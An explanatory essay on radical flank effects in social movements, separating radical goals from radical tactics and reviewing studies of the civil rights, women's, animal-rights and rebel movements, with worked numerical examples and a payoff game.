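# Radical goals and radical tactics in the theory of radical flank effects

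## What a radical flank is, and two ways of being radical

A radical flank is a group within a social movement that goes further than the movement's other groups in what it demands, how it acts, or both. Social scientists study such groups mostly for their effect on more moderate organizations working for the same cause, which they call the radical flank effect. A flank can make moderates seem more reasonable to deal with, but it can also damage their reputation along with its own. Activists and scholars have argued over which is more likely in the civil rights, women's and environmental movements, and the same argument now arises in campaigns about frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems. These debates often fail to distinguish the effects of radical demands from the effects of radical tactics, such as blocking a road.

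### Several groups, several audiences

The idea of a radical flank depends on seeing a movement as more than one organization. In the journal *Acta Sociologica*, the political scientist Jo Freeman (1975) complained that sociologists kept confusing movements with organizations, and so judged a whole movement by the goals and successes of its best-known organization. She described two branches of the American women's movement. The older one began with the National Organization for Women (NOW) in 1966 and had officers, bylaws and boards of directors. The younger one consisted of groups of five to thirty women who shared a culture and a set of publications. A few cities had coordinating committees, but these had no power over what the groups did or thought.

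In a later magazine essay, Freeman (1978) argued that American movements had done best when they were made up of several groups in this way. One group could apply pressure and another could conciliate, and neither had to take responsibility for the other's actions. It is less certain that outsiders hold each group responsible only for its own actions, and much of the theory of flank effects depends on whether they do.

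Each group also has more than one audience, meaning anyone who judges or responds to it, such as the public, funders, governments and target companies. Freeman's 1975 article describes a movement organization as having a double environment, made up of society at large and the movement's own supporters. The two often want incompatible things from the organization, so a group can look reckless to one audience and timid to another at the same time.

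### Where the term comes from

Freeman also used the phrase "radical flank" in her 1975 book *The Politics of Women's Liberation*. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock, two scholars of nonviolent resistance, write in their 2015 article *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* that she meant the parts of the women's movement whose goals differed from those of most of its organizations. Her examples were lesbian and socialist feminists, who she argued raised the bargaining power of reform organizations such as NOW. The original flank was therefore defined by its goals, and a group could belong to it without using radical tactics.

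The sociologist Herbert Haines named the effect in his work on the civil rights movement. In a 1984 article and a 1988 book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream*, he asked whether the rise of black militancy had hurt or helped the older organizations, relying mainly on records of their outside income. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Radical Flank Effects*, he credits earlier writers on the civil rights, feminist, labor and anti-nuclear movements with similar observations. The entry describes a process involving radicals, moderates and third parties outside the movement. Haines judges how radical a group is by the legitimacy that the relevant outside audiences grant to its objectives, rhetoric and tactics.

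By this criterion, no demand or act is radical in itself. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's book, identifies the example on which Haines's thesis depends. White Americans had once regarded the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) as radical. By the 1960s it was a moderate organization because other groups in the movement were more radical, even though it had long demanded integrated schools and protected voting rights.

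Haines ranked seven civil rights organizations from the National Urban League at the moderate end to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) at the radical end. Morgan could not tell how he had chosen them. She pointed out that he left out the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, whose appeal he credits with making moderates more acceptable. Her objection matters for the definition of a radical flank as well as for the data, because SNCC is the most radical group only among the seven that Haines counted. Because the ranking uses a single scale, it also cannot show whether the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) ranks as more radical than the NAACP for its goals or for its tactics.

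The comparison also changes how people see the radicals. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support*, a digest for animal advocates, summarizes an experiment in which participants rated a movement's flank as more extreme when it was the only radical part of the movement than when the whole movement was violent.

### Three criteria

Chenoweth and Schock went through two bodies of research, one on social movements and one on civil resistance (unarmed struggle, usually against a government), and found that the two meant different things by "radical". Writers on social movements applied the word to means and ends alike. Writers on civil resistance looked only at whether a group used violence. Chenoweth and Schock suspect that part of the disagreement about whether flanks help comes from this. They separate three criteria, each with its own ordering:

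- **Methods of action.** Nonviolent direct action, meaning action outside ordinary political channels such as a sit-in, ranks as more radical than conventional politics. Violent direct action ranks as more radical again.
- **Extent of change sought.** Reform is more radical than the status quo, and revolutionary or "maximalist" demands are more radical than reform.
- **Rhetoric, ideology and readiness to compromise.** Violent language is more radical than language without violence, an exclusive ideology more than an inclusive one, and a refusal to compromise more than a willingness to.

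Their own study applies the distinction by comparing campaigns with similarly radical goals. All 106 nonviolent campaigns in it sought to remove a government, liberate a nation or secede, so they could ask what difference an armed group made. They call this a *violent* flank effect and warn that their findings do not extend to radical flanks in general. A flank is usually part of the movement, but they also count armed struggles that shared an opponent with the unarmed campaign and had no tie to it.

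These orderings usually agree with Haines's criterion, but they can miss distinctions that an audience draws. Chenoweth and Schock rank methods by kind, whereas Haines asks what an audience will accept. In South Africa in the 1980s, opponents of apartheid attacked military installations, and some of them murdered alleged collaborators. Both are violent direct action, so they rank equally. Yet Chenoweth and Schock report that the attacks on installations raised activists' morale, and they count the murders among the acts that may have reduced the movement's support among nonwhite South Africans and third parties.

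### Why rhetoric is not a kind of goal

The third criterion is distinct from the second, though the two are easy to confuse because radical talk and radical demands often come from the same people. A goal is what a group wants to bring about. Rhetoric is how the group talks about that goal and about its opponents, and readiness to compromise is how much less than the goal it will accept. Two unions can share the goal of an eight-hour day even if one calls the employer a partner and signs for nine hours, while the other calls him a thief and refuses to sign.

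In a note to the 1975 article, Freeman says that women in the small groups of the women's movement were more likely than women in the older branch to call themselves socialists or use revolutionary language. But their answers on concrete questions, such as abortion, childcare, payment for housewives or the abolition of marriage, did not correspond to their branch. Anyone who inferred their demands from their vocabulary would often have been wrong. Freeman was a close observer of the movement, but she gives no counts.

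The sociologist Deana Rohlinger separates rhetoric from tactics in her work on the American anti-abortion movement. As Chenoweth and Schock summarize it, moderate organizations could benefit from the more extreme language of rigid groups, but had to distance themselves or suffer for it once those groups turned to violence. Rhetoric may also spread between groups. Faunalytics' *The Rhetorical Dimensions Of Radical Flank Effects* describes a comparative history that examines whether rhetoric from groups such as Earth First! and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals explains later changes in the rhetoric of the Sierra Club and the Humane Society of the United States.

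These distinctions are clearer in theory than they are to listeners. Someone who hears a group use revolutionary language will probably assume that its demands are revolutionary, and perhaps its methods too. So researchers who want to vary only a group's goals have to choose their wording carefully.

### Goals against tactics

Leaving rhetoric aside, goals and tactics can each be moderate or radical, which gives four combinations. These categories are rough because goals and tactics each have more than two levels, and the audience decides which goals count as "far-reaching" and which tactics count as "disruptive".

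| | Conventional or lawful tactics | Disruptive, unlawful or violent tactics |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited goals** | The Women's Equity Action League files sex-discrimination complaints against universities | Rainforest Action Network threatens the retailer Staples with protests to make it sell more recycled paper |
| **Far-reaching goals** | Small feminist groups of the early 1970s aim at revolution and run discussion groups and bookstores | The African National Congress (ANC) seeks to overthrow the apartheid state and keeps an armed wing |

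The top-left and bottom-right cells are familiar, and the other two are easier to overlook. Readers tend to think of moderates as groups like the Women's Equity Action League, which took its complaints to a federal department, and of radicals as guerrillas.

Freeman's small groups are an example of far-reaching demands combined with lawful means. They had inherited the goal of revolution from the New Left, and many of their members thought that any cooperation with the "system" was reformist and therefore wrong. They mostly talked to one another about their lives, published, and set up service projects such as day care centers. They had earlier staged "zap actions", such as putting witch hexes on things, but had stopped by the time Freeman wrote. She judged this branch innovative in its ideas but conservative in its practice. Any effect such groups had on NOW probably came from their ideas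 and language, since they caused little disruption.

The Staples dispute is the reverse case. Activists made a modest demand, that the office-supply chain stock more recycled paper, and put pressure on it by threatening protests. Staples responded by asking the Environmental Defense Fund, a more moderate group, for help. The threat of protests can explain that choice without a more ambitious demand.

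A group's place in the grid depends on which groups it is compared with. Like the ANC, the Azanian People's Organization, founded in 1978, supported violence against the state. But it rejected the ANC's multiracialism and wanted to transform the capitalist economy as well as end apartheid. The ANC's goals were moderate by comparison, though Chenoweth and Schock doubt that the Azanian People's Organization had much influence on the struggle in the 1980s.

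When a group with bigger demands also uses rougher methods, an observer who sees the moderates gain or lose cannot tell whether the demands or the methods were responsible. Haines's own case has this problem. According to Chenoweth and Schock, he and others credited the gains of moderate civil rights organizations to both the militant ideology of Black Power and the urban riots. The two came in the same years. A lawful group with sweeping demands, or a disruptive group with small ones, comes closer to isolating one cause.

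### Positive and negative effects, contrast and assimilation

A flank effect is positive if it leaves the moderate groups better off on some stated outcome, such as donations, public support or government concessions, and negative if it leaves them worse off. Both terms describe only what happens to the moderates, not whether the radicals gained.

Two psychological processes, contrast and assimilation, explain many of these effects. Contrast makes a moderate party look milder because its audience compares it with a radical one, while assimilation makes it look more extreme because the audience associates the two. Suppose a teenager asks her parents for a midnight curfew just after her older sister has asked for no curfew at all. Midnight may sound modest by comparison, or the parents may group the sisters together and find the younger one's request worse than they would have on its own. The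 older sister could cause either reaction through her conduct instead of her demand, for example by sneaking out at one in the morning.

Some flank effects can occur without anyone changing their view of how reasonable the moderates are. For example, among the mechanisms that Chenoweth and Schock collect from earlier work, violence may create a political crisis that the authorities settle on the moderates' terms, or it may lead them to repress every group.

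Contrast with radicals does not always help a moderate group, either. On August 26, 1970, NOW led a national women's strike, after which its chapters often grew by 50 to 70 percent. Many of the newcomers were housewives. Freeman says in the 1975 article that they preferred NOW to a women's liberation group partly because it was easier to find and partly because it seemed more respectable. She could not observe how respectable NOW would have looked if these small groups had never existed, so the case illustrates the effect of contrast but does not prove it. Women in the small groups made the same comparison but saw NOW as "reformist", and many of them would not join for some years.

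## How often radical goals and radical tactics occur together

Historical studies can separate the effects of goals and tactics only if enough groups are radical in one way but not the other. Such groups exist, including Freeman's discussion groups and the activists who threatened Staples. But even a partial overlap between radical goals and radical tactics can mislead researchers about which of the two had an effect.

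### How overlap misleads

Suppose that a disruptive flank adds 10 percentage points to public support for the moderates in its movement, and that a flank's goals make no difference. Suppose also that 90% of flanks with radical goals are disruptive, compared with 10% of flanks with more limited goals. Moderates then gain an average of 9 points alongside a flank with radical goals and 1 point alongside a flank with more limited goals. A researcher who compares these averages and ignores tactics will wrongly attribute an 8-point gain to radical goals.

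If the effects add up, the difference this researcher sees is *g* + *t*(*p*₁ − *p*₀), where *g* is the effect of radical goals, *t* is the effect of disruption, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the shares of radical-goal and limited-goal flanks that are disruptive. The second term is the error, and it can be large enough to reverse the conclusion. If the true effect of radical goals were a loss of 5 points for the moderates, the same comparison would show a gain of 3.

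The remedy is to compare flanks with radical and limited goals separately among disruptive flanks and among lawful ones. In the original example, both comparisons correctly show no effect of radical goals. But with 50 flanks of each kind, only five of those with radical goals are lawful, and only five of those with limited goals are disruptive. Each comparison therefore has just five cases on one side, so chance could easily hide a real effect.

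The effect of adopting radical goals also depends on why goals and tactics go together. Radical goals may lead groups to disrupt, for instance because officials refuse to meet anyone who makes such demands. In that case, a flank that adopted radical goals would gain the moderates about 8 points on average through the disruption that followed, and a researcher who held tactics constant would miss this effect. If government repression had instead produced both the radical goals and the disruption, changing the goals alone would do nothing for the moderates.

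### Goals and terrorism in civil wars

Writers on political violence often call groups extremist because of what they do, which makes it circular to say that extremists use extreme methods. Joyce and Fortna (2024), in *Extremism and Terrorism*, avoided this by coding rebel groups' goals separately from their tactics. Their data cover 409 rebel groups in 166 conflicts and 96 countries between 1970 and 2013, but missing information on rebel finances limited the main analyses to the years before 2007.

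Joyce and Fortna measured goals by their distance from the political status quo, using the aims each group stated when the conflict began. In wars over control of the government, a group had extreme goals if it wanted to change the basic ideology of the state, for example from capitalism to communism, or to transform the distribution of power among identity groups, as the ANC did. Rebels who only wanted to replace the leader counted as moderate. In wars over territory, a group had extreme goals if it wanted to redraw borders and moderate goals if it wanted autonomy. For tactics, Joyce and Fortna counted the people each group killed each year in deliberately indiscriminate attacks on civilians, such as the bombing of a market.

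| Extreme goal | Did these groups use deadly terrorism more often? | Did they kill more people? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the state's ideology | Yes, nearly 22% more likely | No clear difference |
| Transform power among identity groups | Probably, but the result is fragile | Yes |
| Redraw borders | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Joyce and Fortna's coefficient for identity goals corresponds to about three times as many deaths a year among groups that might use terrorism at all. The evidence that groups with identity goals were also more likely to turn to terrorism is weaker, and it is not statistically significant when the authors count attacks instead of deaths.

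Joyce and Fortna suggest that secessionists hold back from attacking civilians because a new state needs recognition from other governments, which such attacks would put at risk. They accept that secessionist goals may have no effect. Only 13% of the groups in territorial wars wanted autonomy alone, so there are also few groups to compare secessionists with. The margin of error is wide enough to include an association as strong as the one for ideology, so this result is weak evidence that secessionists are no different.

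Radical goals and radical tactics therefore do overlap in these wars, but only weakly. Even if "22% more likely" means 22 percentage points, the gap is far smaller than the 80 points in the invented example. A 22-point gap would turn a 10-point effect of tactics into an error of about 2 points. But the estimate already adjusts for differences such as the type of regime and the intensity of the fighting, so the raw overlap could be larger.

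Joyce and Fortna suggest that rebels with extreme goals may attack civilians to wreck talks between the government and a more moderate group, because these rebels have more to lose from a compromise. Violence would then tend to come when the moderates were already close to a deal, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the violence had caused the progress. The wish to wreck talks is only one of the reasons Joyce and Fortna propose for a link between extreme goals and attacks on civilians, and they could not test which was at work.

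### From wider demands to violence

Every group in those data had already taken up arms. Testing whether radical demands make that step more likely also requires data on organizations that never fought. *From Claims to Violence* (Vogt, Gleditsch and Cederman 2021) covers 668 organizations that represented 158 ethnic groups between 1946 and 2013, including political parties and other nonviolent bodies. The organizations come from 40 countries, 20 drawn at random from those that had experienced ethnic civil conflict and 20 from those that had not.

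Their scale for demands runs from 0 to 3 and also measures distance from the status quo. An organization scores one point if it seeks a share of national power for an ethnic group that has none. It can score up to two more for territory, one for each step from no territorial rights to regional autonomy to secession. A party that wants both a place in government and regional autonomy for an excluded group scores 2. So does a party that wants secession for a group that is already in government but has no regional autonomy.

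Movements with more organizations made wider demands. The predicted probability that a movement's score would rise from 1 to 2 within a year was about 27 percent higher with the largest number of organizations than with the smallest. Vogt and colleagues scored each movement by its most radical organization, and a larger set of organizations is more likely to contain an extreme one by chance. They got similar results when they used the median organization instead, so chance cannot be the whole explanation.

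Organizations with wider demands were in turn more likely to enter a civil conflict. The coefficients that Vogt and colleagues report imply that each extra point on the scale raised the odds by about 60%. An organization that had just widened its demands had roughly three times the odds of entering a civil conflict the following year. But organizations entered a civil conflict in only about 0.8% of the years in the data, so even triple the average risk is below 3%, and the great majority of organizations that widened their demands did not enter one the next year.

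The Bengali movement in Pakistan illustrates how radical demands can lead to violence. In 1965 the National Awami Party called for full regional autonomy for East Pakistan. A year later its rival, the Awami League, demanded near-independence, with a separate currency, taxes and militia. After the League won the 1970 elections in East Pakistan, the army cracked down, and civil war followed. The demands contributed to the violence largely through the government's reaction to them. Vogt and colleagues also suggest that leaders who have raised their demands fear losing face if they back down.

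Vogt and colleagues admit they cannot rule out that organizations instead demand more because they already expect to fight. As evidence against this explanation, they found that demands made in the first year of a group's political mobilization also predicted conflict, which came more than twenty years later on average.

Vogt and colleagues also found some separation of roles within movements. An organization was less likely to take up arms if its ethnic group had been at war the year before. They connect this with other research suggesting that organizations try to use different strategies from their rivals. Organizations that speak for the same people may therefore choose different methods even when their demands are alike.

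### What rebels can reveal about protest groups

These findings do not show how often protest groups with radical goals are disruptive. Joyce and Fortna point out that parties, unions and advocacy groups with moderate aims mostly work by legal means and never appear in data on rebels. Their absence makes goals and violence look less closely linked than they are in politics as a whole. But nonviolent movements with extreme goals are also missing, which makes the link look closer. Joyce and Fortna give the example of Gandhi, who combined goals the British saw as extreme with an explicitly nonviolent program.

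Radical tactics also differ in severity. A group that would never bomb a market might readily block a road, and groups with modest demands may be as willing to block one as groups with sweeping demands. Christiansen (2021), in *Social Movements and Violence*, notes that most social movements are not violent. The organizations that Vogt and colleagues studied are closer to protest groups, but they count only conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths in a year as violence, and they measure only demands about political power and territory.

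Evidence from civil wars shows that a researcher can code goals and tactics independently, and that the link between them depends on the kind of goal. It also suggests that a group may restrain its tactics when it needs a particular audience's approval. A protest group that depends on sympathetic legislators could have a similar reason to stay within the law, though evidence about secessionists is weak support for saying that it will. Joyce and Fortna knew of no systematic data on how goals and tactics are related across the full range of political organizations.

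### Goals, violence and success in American protest

The sociologist William Gamson studied groups much more like those in debates about radical flanks. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he followed 53 American groups that had challenged the established order between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages. In a summary of research on what makes movements effective, Abigail Fuller reports that he chose the groups at random from hundreds and that 49% won most or all of the advantages they sought.

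*The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) reports Gamson's finding that groups with a single demand succeeded more often than groups with several, and that groups that used violence or other radical tactics succeeded more often than those that did not. The comparison of tactics is weak evidence on its own, because the violent groups may also have differed from the others in their goals, allies or strength. Gamson regarded violence more as a sign that a group was already strong than as the cause of its success.

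Gamson published his data, which allowed others to analyze several characteristics of the groups at once. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, found that groups threatening to replace or destroy established groups usually failed, while groups with many strong alliances tended to succeed. Knowing whether a group had used violence did little to improve predictions of success. Giugni reports that, of five factors, they ranked the absence of such "displacement" goals as the most important and a willingness to use sanctions as the least. In 1992, Frey and colleagues reanalyzed the data using three versions of the sample and also found that groups without displacement goals were more likely to win new advantages.

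Among these groups, goals seem to have mattered more than violence. The evidence is not strong, because dividing 53 groups by both goals and tactics would leave an average of only 13 in each combination. In Jack Goldstone's reanalysis, as Giugni describes it, tactics and organization had no effect, but national crises did. Studies of strikes, where demands probably vary less than across whole movements, have also had conflicting results on violence. Violent strikes did worse than peaceful ones in Italy between 1878 and 1903, but better in France.

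Gamson also measured each group's own success, not its effect on other groups. Giugni relays Morris Zelditch's criticism that one group's success may depend on the fate of another group in the sample. If a violent group frightened an employer into settling with a peaceful one, Gamson's method would count the settlement as a success for peaceful tactics. Stronger flank effects therefore make this kind of comparison less informative about which tactics work.

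### Guessing tactics from goals, and goals from tactics

Audiences often know only a group's goals or only its tactics. A voter may hear that a group wants to abolish an industry without learning how it campaigns, or see a blockade on the news without learning what it is for. The voter then has to guess the other, and some guesses are reasonable when radical goals and radical tactics tend to occur together. In the invented example, a voter who assumed that a flank with radical goals was disruptive would be right nine times out of ten.

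Guessing goals from tactics is less reliable if radical goals are rare. Suppose 20 of every 100 flanks have radical goals. With the same rates as before, 18 of those 20 are disruptive, and so are 8 of the other 80. About 69% of disruptive flanks then have radical goals. If only 5 in 100 flanks have radical goals, the figure falls to about 32%. Someone who saw activists threatening Staples with protests might have assumed they wanted to end logging, when they were asking for more recycled paper.

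People's guesses also depend on which groups they have heard of. Joyce and Fortna observe that the public knows violent radical religious groups best because violence attracts attention. Many strict religious communities, such as the Mennonites, avoid violence and receive much less coverage. People who learn about radicals mainly from the news will probably overestimate how often radical goals and radical tactics occur together.

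Vogt and colleagues argue that governments tend to expect radical action from movements with radical demands and may respond with heavy repression, which can provoke the violence that officials feared. Joyce and Fortna cite scholars who make the reverse inference, from a group's use of terrorism to its extreme aims. Some rebels may want their opponents to draw that inference. Because terrorism drives away moderate supporters, using it can credibly show a government that the group will not settle for a small concession.

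Because of these guesses, a radical demand could affect moderates by leading the public to imagine radical tactics. For example, a lawful group that calls for sweeping change might reduce support for its moderate allies because the public wrongly believes it commits sabotage. Even a historical comparison limited to lawful flanks would then mix the effect of the demand with the effect of the imagined sabotage. Researchers have more control in an experiment. They can tell participants what a group wants and what it does, and vary the two separately, as Simpson, Willer and Feinberg did.

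## Positive and negative effects, and how they are scored

Whether a flank differs from the moderates in its goals or its tactics, researchers must decide what counts as helping the moderates. Calling a flank effect positive means little without saying for whom, on which outcome and over what period. A moderate group may raise record sums in the year its cause loses an election, or win a law and then face years of hostility. Chenoweth and Schock complain that earlier writers often confused short-term "process goals", such as funding and attention, with a movement's final success.

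### Haines's study of civil rights funding

Haines's 1984 article, *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights*, is the best-known attempt to score a flank effect on a single outcome. If black militancy had set off a white backlash against the whole movement, as many people believed, outsiders should have given the moderates less money. Haines collected figures on the "exogenous income" of the seven organizations he studied, meaning money from individuals, churches, labor unions, foundations, corporations, social and fraternal groups, and government. He counted a rise in this income as a helpful effect and a fall as a harmful one.

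The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total rose sharply during the 1960s. SNCC and CORE, the most radical of the seven organizations, received less after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money.

The National Urban League seems to account for much of the increase. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides, plots the funding of the seven organizations from 1952 to 1970 in two charts. The scale runs to $16 million in the chart that includes the Urban League and to only $3.5 million in the other. The Urban League was the most moderate of the seven, so its growth fits Haines's thesis. But because the total depends so heavily on one group, it reveals little about how the NAACP or other moderate organizations fared.

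The data also have large gaps. Morgan points out that 46 percent of the outside income was estimated or missing, and that Haines needed three pages of small print to explain why. The Southern Christian Leadership Conference and CORE would not disclose their full accounts, whereas the records of moderate organizations such as the NAACP were more complete. The finding that moderates gained is therefore better supported than the finding that radicals lost.

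Even complete financial accounts would not reveal why donors gave. According to the slides summarizing their 1986 study, Jenkins and Eckert combined funding records with newspaper data on protests and found that mobilization came before the outside money. Funders favored moderate organizations, especially after the mid-1960s, and gave less after 1973, when disruption had already declined. This timing is consistent with Haines's account, but also with donors simply giving to causes in the news. Some funders also gave to organizations they knew to be militant, apparently because they wanted to support them, so fear of the radicals cannot explain those gifts.

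More money is not necessarily a gain. Jenkins and Eckert thought that outside funding steered organizations toward moderation, though it did not seem to distract the wider movement from Black Power. *The Price of Civil Rights*, which covers an earlier period, attributes a substantial change in the NAACP's agenda partly to its biggest funder, the American Fund for Public Service, or Garland Fund. A member who had joined for the old agenda might reasonably have scored those grants as a loss.

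### Concessions, votes, participation and final success

Haines's second outcome was legislation. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act and the Economic Opportunity Act in 1964, and the Voting Rights Act and the Elementary and Secondary Education Act in 1965. These laws addressed long-standing demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, and Haines argued that officials had chosen the moderate demands over the radical ones during a racial crisis.

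A concession of this kind is closer to what the moderates wanted than income is, but its cause is harder to trace. Morgan, citing Haines's account, describes the laws as a response to actual and threatened violence by groups like the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers. But Huey Newton and Bobby Seale founded the Black Panther Party in October 1966, after Congress had passed all four laws, so the Panthers could not have helped the NAACP win the Voting Rights Act, though they could have helped its income in the late 1960s.

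The effects on public opinion in the same years look less favorable. Chenoweth and Schock cite Omar Wasow's study of thousands of American counties in the 1960s and 1970s. He found that voters near violent protests became more likely to choose Republicans, while voters near nonviolent ones became more likely to choose Democrats. More violent protest also led more people in national surveys to name "law and order" as the country's greatest priority. These results are compatible with Haines's, because a foundation that fears riots can give more money to the Urban League while frightened voters turn against the politicians the League supports.

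Chenoweth and Schock's study of campaigns against governments also shows how a flank's effect on participation can differ from its effect on final success. After adjusting for the country's population, nonviolent campaigns with an armed flank had about 50,000 participants at their peak, while those without one had about 100,000. Larger campaigns succeeded more often, so an armed flank could do indirect harm by reducing participation. But Chenoweth and Schock accept that armed groups may instead appear where campaigns are already small.

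Of the 48 campaigns with an armed flank, 22 ultimately achieved their aims (46%), compared with 35 of the 58 without one (60%). With so few cases, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The gap was wider when the armed group had emerged from within the movement (12 of 29 campaigns succeeded), but that difference disappeared once Chenoweth and Schock took other factors into account. They also report that, in Gamson's study, less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when a more militant group was pursuing the same general interests.

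People in a movement care most about final success, but measuring only that can hide real gains. Chenoweth and Schock counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved all its stated aims within a year of its peak, and they scored limited successes as failures. Under this rule, a campaign to remove a dictator would count as a failure if he stayed in office, even if its armed flank had frightened him into a concession as large as legalizing opposition parties.

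Researchers can also score an effect on the target instead of the movement. Grandy and Hiatt did so in a study of opposition to American hydroelectric facilities from 1987 to 2019. They found that the flank effect hurt businesses where regulators had wide discretion and helped them where regulators had little. A business's loss is often a gain for its moderate opponents, but a radical group's lawsuit may cause a project to fail without making anyone take the moderates more seriously.

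### When to stop counting

Haines's series ends in 1970, about three years before outside funding began to fall. If the radicals' disruption had attracted the money, funding may have fallen because the disruption ended, and a researcher who compared 1957 with 1980 might report a smaller benefit. The end date matters even more when the authorities are slow to react.

Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) was a British campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, an animal-testing company. As Ellefsen recounts in *Taking Sides* (2017), the campaigners got more than 250 companies to cut ties with Huntingdon, including some of the world's wealthiest financial institutions. Huntingdon lost its London Stock Exchange listing in 2001, and its parent company failed to obtain a New York listing in 2005. Anyone who wanted Huntingdon isolated, by whatever means, would have called this a success. The people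 and firms under attack then lobbied the British government, which moved against the campaign.

Moderates suffered some of the harm. Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The ‘Radical Flank Effect’* summarizes a study of the campaign that scored the effects separately for the state, the public and companies. The police directed repression at moderates who had not denounced the radicals, and the public did not distinguish well between moderates and radicals, even when moderates tried to distance themselves. Ellefsen's later article on the whole conflict from 1999 to 2014, *The Unintended Consequences* (2021), adds that the repression had a "chilling effect" on lawful protest. A researcher who studied only the effects on companies up to 2005 could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who studied the freedom to protest up to 2014.

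### Gupta's grid

All these measures leave out what happens to the radicals. In a 2002 paper on regional nationalist movements, the political scientist Devashree Gupta asked separately whether the moderates and the radicals had gained or lost, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Moderates gain | Moderates lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Radicals gain** | The whole movement is stronger | The movement radicalizes (Gupta's negative flank effect) |
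| **Radicals lose** | The moderates win mild concessions (Gupta's positive flank effect) | The whole movement is weaker |

Gupta counts a flank effect as positive only if the radicals lose. Haines defines the effect only by what happens to the moderates, so he would call both outcomes in the left column positive and both in the right column negative, provided that the radicals had caused them. They therefore agree on the sign in only two of the four cells. When a government gives in to the whole movement because it fears the radicals, Haines would count a positive flank effect and Gupta would not.

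Haines's own data may contain both kinds of gain. After 1965 the moderates' income rose while SNCC's and CORE's fell, which is a positive effect by either definition. If SNCC and CORE had been gaining until then along with the rest of the movement, the early 1960s belong in the top-left cell and count as a positive effect only by Haines's definition.

His definition is easier to apply because it requires no data on the radicals. With Gupta's, a researcher can tell whether a movement grew or whether money or influence merely passed from one wing to the other. Under either definition, a gain has to be measured against what would have happened without the radicals. The NAACP's income could have risen in the 1960s and still have been lower than it would have been if SNCC had never existed.

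### Gupta's game

Gupta also used a simple game to explain how a movement arrives at each outcome. It has three steps:

1. The moderates decide whether to separate themselves clearly from the radicals.
2. The target, such as a government, decides whether to make concessions or refuse.
3. If the target refuses, the result depends on its strength. A strong target represses the whole movement, and a weak one cannot.

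Moderates can separate themselves by condemning what the radicals do, or by working through established political channels. *Harmony in Discord* (Rooney, 2024), a bachelor's thesis that applies Gupta's theory to the civil rights movement, explains that they might hesitate because a public split can reduce support for the entire movement. But if the moderates' signal is unclear, the target can tie them to the radicals' actions.

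If the moderates separate from the radicals and the target concedes, the moderates are rewarded and the radicals lose out. If they have not separated, any concession goes to the whole movement. If a weak target refuses, moderates who stood with the radicals share in the movement's victory, but those who had separated lose ground as the movement radicalizes, presumably because their supporters conclude that moderation earned them nothing.

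The table below lists the moderates' payoff for each ending. The numbers are invented, not taken from Gupta or any real movement.

| | Target concedes | Strong target refuses | Weak target refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderates separate** | They alone win concessions: 3 | Repression: −2 | The movement radicalizes: −1 |
| **Moderates do not separate** | The whole movement gains: 2 | Repression: −2 | The whole movement gains: 2 |

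Suppose that the target concedes with probability 0.4 if the moderates separate and 0.1 if they do not. The moderates think there is an 80% chance that the target is strong. If they separate and it refuses, their expected payoff is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−1) = −1.8, so the expected payoff from separating is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−1.8) = 0.12. If they do not separate and it refuses, their expected payoff is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 2 = −1.2. The expected payoff from not separating is therefore 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1.2) = −0.88, so the moderates should separate.

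If the chance of a strong target is only 30%, the same arithmetic gives 0.42 for separating and 0.92 for not separating, so the moderates should stand with the radicals. If *q* is the chance that the target is strong, separating is worth 0.6 − 0.6*q* and not separating is worth 2 − 3.6*q*. The two are equal when *q* is about 0.47. As *q* rises, the value of not separating falls six times as fast as the value of separating, because it depends much more on the target being too weak to repress anyone.

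The moderates' choice is also hard to judge from its result. With an 80% chance of a strong target, moderates who sensibly separate still end up with repression or a radicalized movement 60% of the time. A historian looking at one such case would probably conclude that separating had been a mistake.

Whether the radicals helped the moderates depends on how the value of the moderates' best available choice compares with what they could have expected alone. Suppose that value is 0.12. If the moderates could have expected nothing alone, the radicals helped slightly. If they could have expected 0.5, the radicals hurt them, even though the moderates responded as well as they could.

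Separating moderates from radicals seems to have worked in the Texas women's movement. In *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015), McCammon, Bergner and Arch studied the movement's campaign for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. They found that conflict within the movement contributed to a flank effect that benefited activists. According to Chenoweth and Schock's summary, moderates could appeal to political elites by publicly distancing themselves from radicals.

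### What the game leaves out

The calculation above used the same chance of concession for strong and weak targets, which is convenient but unlikely to be right. In Rooney's account of Gupta's theory, a government that is confident it can repress a movement has little reason to bargain, while a vulnerable one may reward the moderates to strengthen its own position. Suppose that a weak target concedes to separated moderates with probability 0.6, and a strong one still with probability 0.4. If there is a 30% chance that the target is strong, separating is worth 0.98 and standing with the radicals is worth 0.92, which reverses the earlier advice to stick together. The greater chance of concession doesn't help moderates who have not separated, because a weak target is worth 2 to them whether it concedes or refuses.

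The cost of the concession also matters. Gupta distinguishes direct costs, such as money diverted from other projects, from indirect ones, such as the loss of a government's own supporters. Rooney finds all of Gupta's conditions present in the civil rights movement: a divided movement, outsiders who recognized the division, moderates who set themselves apart, a vulnerable government and concessions it could bear. This is weak support for the theory, since it is one case, which Rooney chose because scholars already considered its effect positive. Rooney also notes that Gupta sets no threshold for when a condition is present.

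The dates are again a problem. Rooney uses the Panthers as the radical flank and the Voting Rights Act as one of the concessions, but the Act passed in 1965, a year before the Panthers were founded. Rooney attributes the pressure for the law to Bloody Sunday in March 1965, when police attacked a peaceful march. A government can be vulnerable for reasons unrelated to a radical flank.

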